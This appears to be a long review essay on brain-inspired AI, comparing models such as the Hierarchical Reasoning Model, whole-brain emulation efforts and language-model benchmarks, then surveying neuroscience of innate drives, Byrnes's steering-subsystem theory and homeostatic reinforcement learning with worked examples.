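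The theory of complementary learning systems, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly's explanation of replay, relies on the same kind of mixing. The hippocampus also stores each episode in a sparse pattern of activity, so two similar episodes share few active neurons and are less likely to overwrite each other. Sleep seems to help the brain discard useless details as well as keep important ones. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine influence whether a connection between neurons changes and by how much. Zador and colleagues want engineers to build AI with several memory systems that work at different speeds, as the brain's do.

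Fellous and colleagues report that attempts at continual training have degraded what language models learned first. Developers work around this by letting a model search stored documents or by giving it a context window (the text it can process at once) of up to millions of word pieces. Zador and colleagues object that such methods "simulate memory without implementing learning".

Results from 2026 suggest that these workarounds achieve more than the objection implies. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to learn each one by playing it. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. So a model can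 learn a good deal within its context, and how much depends heavily on how that context is managed. But the games are short, and nobody has shown that accumulated notes can replace the changes in a doctor's brain over a career.

### Data, energy and bodies

The claim that AI needs too many examples combines the problem of training a model with that of teaching a trained model a new task. Training a language model takes vastly more text than a child hears, and Zador and colleagues hope that genome-like rules for setting the starting weights would reduce the amount. But a trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input.

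The first two ARC-AGI benchmarks test this second ability. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after", works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, in February 2026. Rao and colleagues had cited that version in late 2025 as a task on which models that reason step by step generalise poorly, but this is now out of date.

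The energy comparison also depends on whether training is counted per model or per user. Zador and colleagues put the training of a leading language model at around 50 GWh, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. A brain therefore uses about 3.5 MWh in its first twenty years, so one training run takes as much energy as about 14,000 brains use in that time. But many people can use the same trained model. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy would be half a kilowatt-hour each, plus the energy needed to run the model.

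Brains save energy partly because few neurons fire at any moment and because their connections both store information and compute with it. An ordinary chip has to move data between memory and processor, which takes far more energy than the arithmetic. Intel's Loihi 2 chip imitates the brain by computing only when a simulated neuron fires. Zador and colleagues contrast this with language models that use billions of weights at every step whatever the input, but many recent models use only some of their weights at a time. DeepSeek's V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word piece. This is much cruder than the brain's sparse firing, but it already achieves part of the energy saving on ordinary chips.

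The gap between artificial and natural intelligence is easiest to see in physical tasks. Zador and colleagues point out that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. One mechanism they would copy is layered control. When the head turns, a reflex moves the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds, too fast for the cortex to take part. If new glasses make the reflex inaccurate, the cerebellum corrects it over hours or days, then passes the correction to the brainstem. A robot could similarly use fast, simple controllers with guaranteed limits underneath a slower planner that learns. They would also design the body and its controller together, since springy limbs can help with balance, leaving less for the controller to do.

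Robots have improved without much of this. Zador and colleagues cite robots that learned to walk in simulation and drones that learned to race at champion level through reinforcement learning. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in, though the robots often made mistakes. Household work is still much harder for AI than examinations are, so this gap has narrowed less than the others. That doesn't settle whether general intelligence needs a body, because a machine could be excellent at law and still very bad at housework.

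### Planning with a cognitive map

*Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the clearest recent attempts to turn brain mechanisms into a working program. Its planner represents each situation as a point on a learned map and each action as an arrow from one point to another, so it can choose actions that point towards its goal.

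The planner first explores and learns to predict where each action leads. If s is the current point, a the action and V the table of learned arrows, its prediction is

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = s_t + V a_t$$

It also learns an inverse table, W, which turns a difference between two points into scores for the actions that would produce it. To plan, it applies W to the difference between the goal and its current point, adds random noise to the scores, picks the highest-scoring action, and predicts the point that action would lead to. It then repeats these steps from the predicted point.

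Suppose the map has two dimensions, the planner is at (0, 0) and the goal is at (3, 1). One action moves 1 along the first axis and another moves 1 along the second. In a simple version, W scores them 3 and 1. The planner picks the first action, simulates moving to (1, 0), and then scores the actions 2 and 1. With enough noise, it will sometimes start with the second action and find a different route. Maps for abstract problems have about 1,000 dimensions, but the procedure is the same. If the goal changes, the planner only has to subtract its position from the new goal, whereas many reinforcement learning systems would have to learn again.

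In an arena, the planner's imagined routes looked much like the replay that neuroscientists have recorded from rats, including detours around new barriers. The routes could also cross a quarter of the arena that the planner had never explored, though this is less impressive because the modellers calculated the map's code for every location from a formula instead of making the planner learn it.

In a harder test, the planner had to break silhouettes down into the building blocks that formed them. After learning from silhouettes of five blocks, it solved silhouettes of eight blocks almost every time, even with few attempts. It did much better than a reinforcement learning program and a conventional planner when each could make fewer than twenty attempts. In a separate test on networks of places, standard search algorithms always found the best set of routes, while the planner's routes were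 nearly as good on small networks and slightly worse on large ones. But the planner examined far fewer places and needed no extra time when the goal changed.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that slower search programs can solve harder problems, and that a U-shaped obstacle can trap their planner unless they increase the noise, which may make the planner less stable. Graz University of Technology (2026) describes the work as early-stage and not intended to rival language models. The work is still good evidence for borrowing an algorithm from the brain, because the map accounts for most of the performance in the silhouette task and the learning rules are simple enough for low-power chips. The claim of low energy use is mainly about what such chips could do.

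### A circuit that learned like an animal

Researchers at Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University aimed instead to make a model as faithful to the brain as they could. MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery* describes how they built small circuits of a few simulated neurons and joined them into four parts: a cortex, a striatum, a brainstem, and a group of cells that release acetylcholine. In the cortex, for example, neurons compete through inhibitory cells until one group silences the rest.

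The model had to sort patterns of dots into two categories. At first the acetylcholine cells added noise, which made the model try different responses. As it learned which responses worked, its cortex and striatum suppressed those cells and its choices became more consistent. The researchers had not trained it on animal data, yet it learned with almost the same erratic progress as laboratory animals. Its cortex and striatum also began to oscillate in step, as they do in animals.

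The activity of about 20% of the simulated neurons predicted mistakes. The researchers first took this for a quirk of the model, then found similar neurons in recordings they already had from animals. Earl Miller, one of the researchers, suggests that such neurons may help an animal try alternatives in case the rules change. Finding them in the animal recordings supports the model more strongly than its learning curve does, because nobody had designed the model to have them.

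The model has achieved very little as AI, since much simpler programs can learn to sort dots. The peer-reviewed paper, *Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code*, presents it as a way to link cell activity to thought and disorders. Members of the team have founded a company to apply it to drug development. The model shows that a system can be much more like a brain than any language model is without being more intelligent.

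### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The best test so far of whether a brain-inspired design helps with reasoning began with *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, published in June 2025 by Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore. Their network had only 27 million weights and learned from about 1,000 examples per type of problem. They reported that it solved hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes and scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the grid puzzles, more than several much larger language models did. They credited a design based on the brain's hierarchy, in which some regions work more slowly than others.

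The network has a fast module, L, for details and a slow module, H, for planning. If x is the puzzle and z_L and z_H are the two modules' current states, the updates are

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L, z_H, x) \quad \text{(several times)}$$

$$z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H, z_L) \quad \text{(once)}$$

In the standard version, L updates twice for each update of H, and the network goes through this cycle twice before it produces an answer. An outer loop then lets it start from its previous state and try to improve the answer, up to 16 times. A separate output learns when to stop.

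ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that are not public for *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation called impressive for a model of its size, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time to find out what produced the score.

An ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about 5 percentage points of the two-module network, although it had not been tuned and used less computation. The outer loop mattered much more. Letting the network revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass in the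 test.

The small number of examples is also misleading. For ARC-AGI, the system used 960 tasks and made up to about 1,000 versions of each by rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids, so it trained on hundreds of thousands of puzzles. (About 300 versions of each would have done nearly as well.) The tasks included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test puzzles themselves. When ARC Prize trained the network only on the worked examples from the 400 public test puzzles, it still scored 31%, down from 41%. Most of its success therefore came from training on the worked examples for the same puzzles it was tested on.

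The network also had to learn each puzzle in advance. When it solves one, it gets the new grid and a code number whose meaning it learned in training, but not the worked examples. It can't attempt a puzzle whose number it has never seen, whereas a person can look at a few examples of a new puzzle and start.

A few months later, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, removed most of the supposed brain structure. The Tiny Recursive Model has one network with two layers and 7 million weights. It repeatedly updates a scratchpad, then uses it to improve a draft answer. Its design does not rely on a theory of fast and slow brain regions. It reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize gave the paper first place in its 2025 paper awards.

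| System | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, as its authors reported | 27 million | 41% | – |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model, as ARC Prize measured | 27 million | 32% | 2% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, as Jolicoeur-Martineau reported | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition | – | – | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | undisclosed | 98% | 77% |

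The rows use different sets of puzzles, so small differences in score mean little. The small models scored remarkably well for their size, but by early 2026 they were well behind larger models. They also weren't clearly cheaper to use. ARC Prize's test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model cost $1.48 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $0.52. Only the first figure includes training, but someone with a new puzzle would have to train the small model again.

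Later research also attributes the small models' success to repetition rather than hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that analyses suggest this, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) says that tests have ruled out the two-module split as the main cause of the performance. The second paper also reports raising the original model's score on very hard Sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9% with several additions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs and found that the designs that feed their state back into themselves kept correcting wrong cells over 16 steps, while a plain transformer stayed at more than 30 wrong cells.

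The tests support repetition, a very general principle that AI already had, but give little support to the specific idea about fast and slow modules that Wang and colleagues took from neuroscience. Supporters of NeuroAI could fairly reply that repetition is also a feature of brains. Zador and colleagues note that the cortex has at least as many feedback connections as forward ones, and that AI makes up for their absence by stacking more layers. But engineers have used recurrent networks since the 1980s, and in 2018 the Universal Transformer combined a repeated transformer with a learned rule for when to stop. A language model that writes out its reasoning also reuses its own output at each step.

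### Copying a whole brain

Whole brain emulation would copy all of the brain's features instead of guessing which ones matter. The fruit fly's wiring map has made this approach much more concrete, and researchers have used the map to simulate parts of the fly's behaviour.

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a simulation of nearly the whole fly brain in 2024. They gave every neuron the same simple rule for adding up its inputs and firing, and took the connections from the map. The simulation did not learn and had no body. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons that real flies need in order to start feeding. The simulation also made correct predictions about which neurons would make a fly extend its mouthparts.

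Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system in the same year. The wiring map showed which cells connect, but not how strong each connection is or how quickly each type of cell responds, so they trained the network to detect motion and used the training to estimate these missing values. The result agreed with experimental measurements from 26 studies. This is one of the best demonstrations of a wiring map's value, but it also shows how much the map leaves out, since the researchers needed to know what the circuit was for.

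Emulating a brain requires a good theory of how neurons work, though it may not require a full theory of thought. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. A wiring map usually can't show how chemicals released across the brain change the way a circuit works, and it doesn't contain the rules by which connections strengthen and weaken. Without those rules, a copied brain might react as the original did when it was scanned but never learn anything new.

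Mapping larger brains is still very laborious. In 2025 the MICrONS project published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 523 million connections, and the activity of some 75,000 of its neurons. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 times larger. Later that year a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications used the Fugaku supercomputer to simulate a mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team used data on typical cells and connections, so the result was a simulation of a generic cortex rather than an emulation built from a scan of one mouse.

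Zador and colleagues forecast a coarse copy of a mouse brain within five years, which looks possible only if "coarse" is defined very loosely. They forecast a primate copy in ten years and a human one in twenty, and argue that such long forecasts tend to be too cautious, citing the Human Genome Project, which finished ahead of schedule. But researchers on that project knew what they had to measure. Researchers don't yet know how much detail about each connection they need to copy a human brain, and the answer could change the amount of work enormously. Whether anyone should aim for emulation before other kinds of AI is a separate policy question.

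### Can language models become generally intelligent?

None of these projects has produced a rival to language models, so much of the case for a brain-like approach depends on whether language models will reach a limit. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes argues that they will. He thinks people are too impressed by the models' answers to hard exam questions and overlook what the models can't do. His example is founding a company and growing it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue. People can do this, but he writes that today's models can't do it without human help, because they need somebody to keep assigning them tasks and putting the project back on track.

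Byrnes attributes the limitation to the models getting most of their ability from imitating human text, so they struggle to work out things that people have not. Groups of humans invented language and science from nothing, he argues, and no number of today's language models could do the same without human language in their training data. He thinks a brain-like AGI could, because it would use the same kind of algorithm that human brains used to do it. He expects superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years, but concedes that it could arrive before or after that.

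The strongest form of the claim about new knowledge is now hard to defend. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI says some of the others could contain errors. Byrnes could answer that mathematics is a special case, because a program can check a proof and reward the model for a correct one. That answer is reasonable, but it changes the argument. Developers now give language models a lot of reinforcement learning, so a limit on pure imitation need not be a limit on them. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning will work in areas such as business, where no program can check a decision and the result may take years to arrive.

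The claim about long projects has held up better, though the gap is shrinking. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Five years of one person's work is about 10,000 hours, or 625 times as long. If the figure doubled every four months, as some recent estimates suggest, it would reach 10,000 hours in a little over three years. But METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, while founding a company involves other people, changing goals and decisions about what to do next.

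Evidence from less tidy work supports Byrnes more. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. These agents could do much of the work, but they still needed people to judge its quality.

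Fellous and colleagues hypothesise a different limit, that general intelligence requires a body, and point out that every agreed example of it has one. Rao and colleagues similarly argue that a model which has never squeezed an avocado understands "soft" only through its association with other words. Byrnes disagrees that a body is necessary, citing Christopher Nolan, an Irish writer who won acclaim despite lifelong quadriplegia. He adds that developers could supply a virtual body if one turned out to be necessary. The fact that all known general intelligences have bodies also doesn't show that a body is essential, since they all have blood too.

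The same reasoning limits the case for brain-like AI. The existence of the human brain proves that some algorithm can produce general intelligence, but not that every successful algorithm must resemble the brain's. Developers can also add missing abilities to language models one at a time. Rao and colleagues propose a system in which transformers predict what will happen, separate networks choose actions, and copies of those actions go back to the predictors. If a system like that also learned continually and could run a company on its own, Byrnes could say that it had become brain-like, and his opponents could say that a language model had succeeded.

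## Where do a brain's motives come from?

A learner that corrects its values with reward prediction errors needs a source of reward. Genes can make juice rewarding fairly easily, by building a tongue that detects sugar and a nerve that carries the signal to the brainstem. But people also work for exam grades and worry about what their colleagues think, and the genome contains no description of an exam or a colleague.

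Steven Byrnes gives one of the most detailed answers in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a book-length preprint. He argues that all human desires, even for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. It is hard to explain how innate circuits could respond to something like an exam. Each person's cortex forms its concepts during life, and the neurons that represent "exam" may be in different places in different people, so genes cannot direct a nerve fibre from those neurons to the fear circuits. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a preprint in which Byrnes sketches a solution, describes everything a person knows as a large unlabelled data structure. An insult puts that structure into a certain state, which must somehow trigger an innate reaction. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this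 kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

Byrnes divides the brain by how each part gets its abilities. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he assigns over 90% of the brain's volume to a *learning subsystem*. This includes the cortex (in which he counts the hippocampus) and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. He claims that the signals from these parts are at first no more helpful to the animal than random signals, and become useful only through learning. Genes still set the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns. An untrained artificial network is similar, since its weights are random but its design makes some patterns easier to learn than others.

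The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the *steering subsystem*. It controls innate reactions and sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Similar learning machinery can produce a squirrel that buries nuts and a human who seeks status because their steering subsystems reward different things. Steering circuits can also change a little. In mice, for example, winning fights strengthens a hypothalamic connection, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes regards this as closer to a counter than to a learning algorithm.

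If the steering subsystem can't use the cortex's concepts, it needs senses of its own. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, provides one. In 2013 Melis Yilmaz and Markus Meister showed mice a dark disc expanding overhead, like a bird diving at them, and the mice fled to a shelter or froze. Other researchers have since traced the escape reaction to the superior colliculus and its connections in the brainstem. Genes can wire up a reaction like this because the cells involved develop in predictable places.

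### From a crawling shape to the word "spider"

Byrnes uses fear of spiders to explain how an innate reaction could spread to learned concepts. Suppose a child's brainstem has a crude detector for small things that skitter. When it fires, her heart speeds up and she feels jittery. Her eyes and attention turn to the thing, so her cortex switches from representing her daydream to representing a spider.

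Meanwhile a group of neurons, probably in the striatum or amygdala, learns to predict the brainstem's reaction a fraction of a second ahead. Byrnes calls this a *short-term predictor*. Its inputs come from the cortex, and the brainstem supplies the correct answer. In the simplest version, x_i is 1 when a cortical pattern is active and 0 otherwise, w_i is the weight of that pattern, and y is the strength of the reaction:

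$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(y - \hat{y})\,x_i$$

This is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with an innate reaction in place of juice. Let α be 0.5, and suppose the child meets her first spider in the kitchen. The "spider" and "kitchen" patterns are both active, the prediction is 0 and the reaction is 1, so both weights rise to 0.5. The next day she walks into the kitchen, the predictor outputs 0.5, and she feels uneasy. Nothing happens, so after a while her brainstem overrides the alarm. That makes the correct answer 0, and the kitchen's weight falls to 0.25. Then she meets a spider in the garden, and the spider's weight rises to 0.75. (The garden ends up with 0.25, like the kitchen.)

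Now her brother tells her there is a spider behind her. Her cortex has learned what the word means, so hearing it activates the spider pattern, and the predictor outputs 0.75. The brainstem's own detector has detected nothing, but Byrnes proposes that an innate circuit lets the prediction through when it lacks strong evidence. So she shivers, although nothing in her brainstem represents spiders or English.

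The shift of attention matters because the predictor assigns credit to whatever the cortex is representing at the time. If her attention didn't shift, the child might come to fear her daydream. Byrnes therefore suggests that a predictor like this one learns only while attention is on what the eyes see, not during imagination.

While a circuit is letting the prediction through, the prediction is also used as the correct answer, so there is no error and the weights don't change. This could explain why a fear lasts for years in someone who always leaves when it starts. Byrnes thinks that people who stay at the top of a ladder until they calm down can lose their fear of heights because the brainstem eventually overrides the alarm and corrects the predictor. But fears often return some time after this kind of treatment, which the simple version of this account, where the weight just falls, does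 not predict. Their return suggests that the old association survives and competes with a new one.

It is also unclear whether people have an innate spider detector. Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found in 2017 that six-month-old babies' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, but wide pupils show arousal, not necessarily fear. In the 1980s Susan Mineka and Michael Cook found that laboratory-raised monkeys, which were not initially afraid of snakes, became afraid of toy snakes after watching videos of other monkeys reacting to them with fear. Similar videos did not make them afraid of flowers. The innate part may therefore be only a readiness to learn certain fears. Byrnes's scheme could accommodate this with a weaker detector, but the spider example would then need an extra step.

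### Many training signals

Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. One would estimate how good a thought is overall, much like value in reinforcement learning, and others would predict reactions such as goosebumps, crying or fleeing.

The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone and two colleagues had made a related proposal in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016). They suggested that evolution has given different brain areas different *cost functions*, scores that a learner tries to make as small as possible, such as the error in predicting the next sound. One area may generate the cost function for another, and the cost functions may change with age, guiding a baby first to simple visual contrasts and later to faces. In this account, reward is only one of many signals that train the brain.

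A program that Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman published in 2012 shows how such a sequence could work. It started with a simple detector for moments when one thing sets another in motion. The thing that starts the motion is often a hand, so the program learned to recognise hands from these moments. People tend to look at what they are handling, so it then used the position of the hand to learn to judge from a face where someone was looking. Each skill supplied the training signal for the next, and only the first detector had to be built in. The program shows that a very simple innate cue can be enough, though babies may learn these skills differently.

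Songbirds provide better evidence that brains can generate their own training signals. A young zebra finch memorises an older bird's song, then practises thousands of times until its own song matches. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues played distorted sound over one syllable of adult finches' songs about half the times they sang it, so the birds seemed to hear themselves make mistakes. Dopamine neurons fired less after a distorted syllable, and fired more when the same syllable was left undistorted. The birds got no food or other outside reward, so the signal must have come from comparing the sound with a standard inside the brain. In an essay for Asterisk, Marblestone adds that these error signals are suppressed when a bird sings to a mate, and that fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each serving its own compartment of the fly's learning centre. He thinks such findings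 support Byrnes's general scheme, but calls it "far from validated in its details".

### Hunger, faces and imprinting

Hunger, the best-studied innate drive, depends on the hypothalamus. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate hunger cells there, called AgRP neurons, in well-fed mice. The mice began to eat voraciously within minutes, without any training. In 2015 Nicholas Betley and colleagues showed that mice avoid flavours and places they had experienced while these neurons were active, so the neurons' activity seems to be unpleasant.

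Recordings from the same neurons fit Byrnes's idea that innate circuits use learned predictions. Yiming Chen and colleagues found in 2015 that the neurons go quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees and smells food, before it takes a bite. The mouse's body is still short of energy, so the neurons must be responding to a prediction. Later experiments found that learned cues for food can quiet them too. Because this hunger signal falls before the meal, it is harder to explain why the mouse goes on to eat. Part of the answer may be that the urge to eat outlasts the neurons' activity, which Chen and colleagues found in 2016 by activating the neurons before giving mice food.

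Newborn babies appear to have an innate bias towards faces. In 1991 Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues moved simple pictures past babies who were mostly less than an hour old. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Morton and Johnson proposed that circuits below the cortex direct a newborn's gaze to faces, and that the cortex learns about individual faces from the resulting experience. The experiment did not identify which part of the brain was responsible for the bias.

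Imprinting in chicks provides the missing anatomical evidence. A chick learns to follow the first conspicuous moving thing it sees, which is normally its mother. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn and colleagues trained some chicks on a red box and others on a stuffed hen, then damaged a small region of the forebrain. The damage impaired the chicks' preference for the box but had much less effect on their preference for the hen. Chicks raised in the dark also came to prefer a hen, though they had never seen one. These birds therefore have an innate attraction to hen-like shapes and a separate forebrain system that learns what a particular object looks like. This is very close to the division Byrnes proposes.

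Surveys of cell types offer more indirect support. In 2023 a team including Fei Chen and Evan Macosko measured which genes were active in several million mouse brain cells and sorted the cells into about 5,000 types. A disproportionate number of these types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and the rest of the brainstem. Marblestone argues that this pattern would be expected if those regions held many specific innate instructions while the cortex held a general learning algorithm. But these regions also control functions such as breathing, temperature and hormones, so they would need many kinds of cell even if they didn't train other parts of the brain.

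### Reward as relief of a need

To make reward depend on the state of the body, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined a primary reward as an outcome that fulfils a bodily need. In the simplest case, the body has a store h and a set point h*, the *drive* D is the distance between them, and reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

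$$D_t = |h^* - h_t| \qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

Suppose the set point is 10 and the food adds 3 to the store. If the store is at 4, eating raises it to 7, the drive falls from 6 to 3, and the reward is +3. If the store is at 9, eating raises it to 12, the drive grows from 1 to 2, and the reward is −1. The full model combines several needs and raises each one's distance from its set point to a power, so that food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal. With squared distances, for example, the reward for the same food is 36 − 9 = 27 when the store is at 4 and 16 − 1 = 15 when it is at 6.

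This definition lets Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking reward is equivalent to keeping the body stable. Most of the terms in the discounted return combine:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

The animal can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can only get more reward by keeping its later drives small. The equation also gives discounting a biological purpose, which is to favor an animal that eats promptly over one that nearly starves before recovering. Without discounting, the two would score the same, because the total reward over a finite period is just the first drive minus the last.

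Food takes time to reach the blood, however, so the brain has to estimate its benefit from taste and other early signs. That could explain why sweeteners without calories are rewarding.

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested how quickly a change in need affects behaviour. Their rats learned that one lever signalled a squirt of disgustingly strong salt water into the mouth, and they avoided it. The researchers then used drugs to give the rats a salt craving for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it before they had tasted salt in this new state. If the rats had stored only a single value for the lever, they would have stayed away, so they must have remembered that it meant salt and combined that with their present need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*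 applies the need-reduction model to dopamine responses to salt. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* extends the approach to eating over longer periods.

Some motives, such as curiosity, are hard to describe as needs with a set point. Harry Harlow found in 1950 that monkeys would repeatedly take apart mechanical puzzles without a food reward. A modeller could invent a set point for curiosity, but without a separate way to measure it, the model would only redescribe the behaviour. The need for company fits a set-point model better. Marblestone cites work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory on a hypothalamic circuit in mice that makes isolation unpleasant and leads them to interact more when reunited.

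### How much of the cortex is learned?

Many psychologists reject the idea that the cortex starts out useless. Elizabeth Spelke, Susan Carey and others argue that infants have innate *core knowledge* of objects, number and other people. In 1992, Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a doll, hid it behind a screen and added a second. The babies looked longer when the screen came down to reveal one doll than when it revealed two, as if they had expected two.

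Byrnes asks whether a result of this kind is reliable, whether the baby could have learned the ability, and which part of the brain produces it. He points out that even a three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, so the babies Wynn tested had plenty of time to learn. In 2009, Véronique Izard and colleagues avoided most of this problem by testing babies who were at most a few days old. After hearing groups of a certain number of sounds, such as four or twelve, the babies looked longer at pictures with the same number of objects. Byrnes would have to attribute this ability to learning in the womb, very fast learning or circuits outside the cortex, and none of these is obviously right.

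His doubts about reliability are justified for at least one finding about motives. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Wynn and Paul Bloom reported that babies of six and ten months nearly always preferred a puppet that had helped another character up a hill to one that had pushed it down. This suggested that a liking for helpful behaviour develops very early and might be innate. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 500 babies, about half chose the helper, as expected by chance.

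Two animal experiments support the role of learning more directly. Mriganka Sur's group rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. When the ferrets grew up, they responded as if they saw lights that only the rerouted side could detect. In 2017 Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported on monkeys that never saw a face because their keepers wore masks. The monkeys' visual cortex developed patches that respond to hands, but not the usual patches that respond to faces. However, these monkeys also lacked the usual tendency to look at faces, whereas monkeys in a similar earlier experiment by Yoichi Sugita did prefer to look at them. The innate bias towards faces may need experience to persist.

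Evidence also suggests that the cortex has some order before an animal has seen anything. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that some cells in very young kittens with no experience of patterned vision already responded to edges at particular angles. Before the eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and could train the cortex. Byrnes would count this as learning from scratch, because his definition doesn't require the training data to come from the outside world. Blocking or altering the waves makes the cortex's map of the visual field less precise, but a rough map remains because chemical signals guide the growing fibres. Byrnes could call that rough map architecture. This makes his hypothesis harder to test, because there is no sharp line between an innate wiring plan and innate starting weights.

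Anthony Zador argues that the genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, an argument that can support either side. The human cerebellum has some 50 billion granule cells with about four inputs each, or 200 billion connections. Even if the genome's 6 billion bits encoded nothing else, there would be only 0.03 bits per connection. Byrnes infers that the exact connections there are random on a small scale, so the cells that receive the granule cells' output have to learn what the signals mean. Zador instead expects compact genetic rules to specify much of the wiring. In 2024, he and his colleagues compressed the weights of some trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, and the networks still performed well without further training.

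So a small genome could in principle give the cortex useful starting weights, though this does not show that it does. Byrnes fairly criticizes Zador's original paper for never considering that the cortex and the brainstem might differ greatly in how much they learn. An animal that can walk soon after birth might rely mainly on its brainstem and spinal cord. To decide between the two views, researchers would need to record from the cortex before it has had any chance to learn, even from its own spontaneous activity.

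### Expectations in place of rewards

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does without a separate reward function. It holds that an animal is built to expect to be in states that keep it alive, and acts to make its observations match that expectation. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability that the animal's model gives to o. Suppose an animal expects a body temperature of 37°C with probability 0.9 and 35°C with probability 0.1. The surprise is 0.11 at 37°C and 2.30 at 35°C, so a cold animal reduces its surprise by finding somewhere warm.

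A common objection is that such an animal should sit in a dark, quiet room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston and colleagues reply that an animal which expects to be well fed and to explore would find the dark room more and more surprising. That answers the objection, but it puts the motives into the expectations. Anyone can turn a reward r(o) into an expectation by making p(o) proportional to e^{r(o)}, which gives

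$$-\ln p(o) = -r(o) + \text{constant}$$

The least surprising observation is then the most rewarding one. The theory still has to explain how genes could specify an expectation about exams or friends, so it doesn't avoid the symbol grounding problem.

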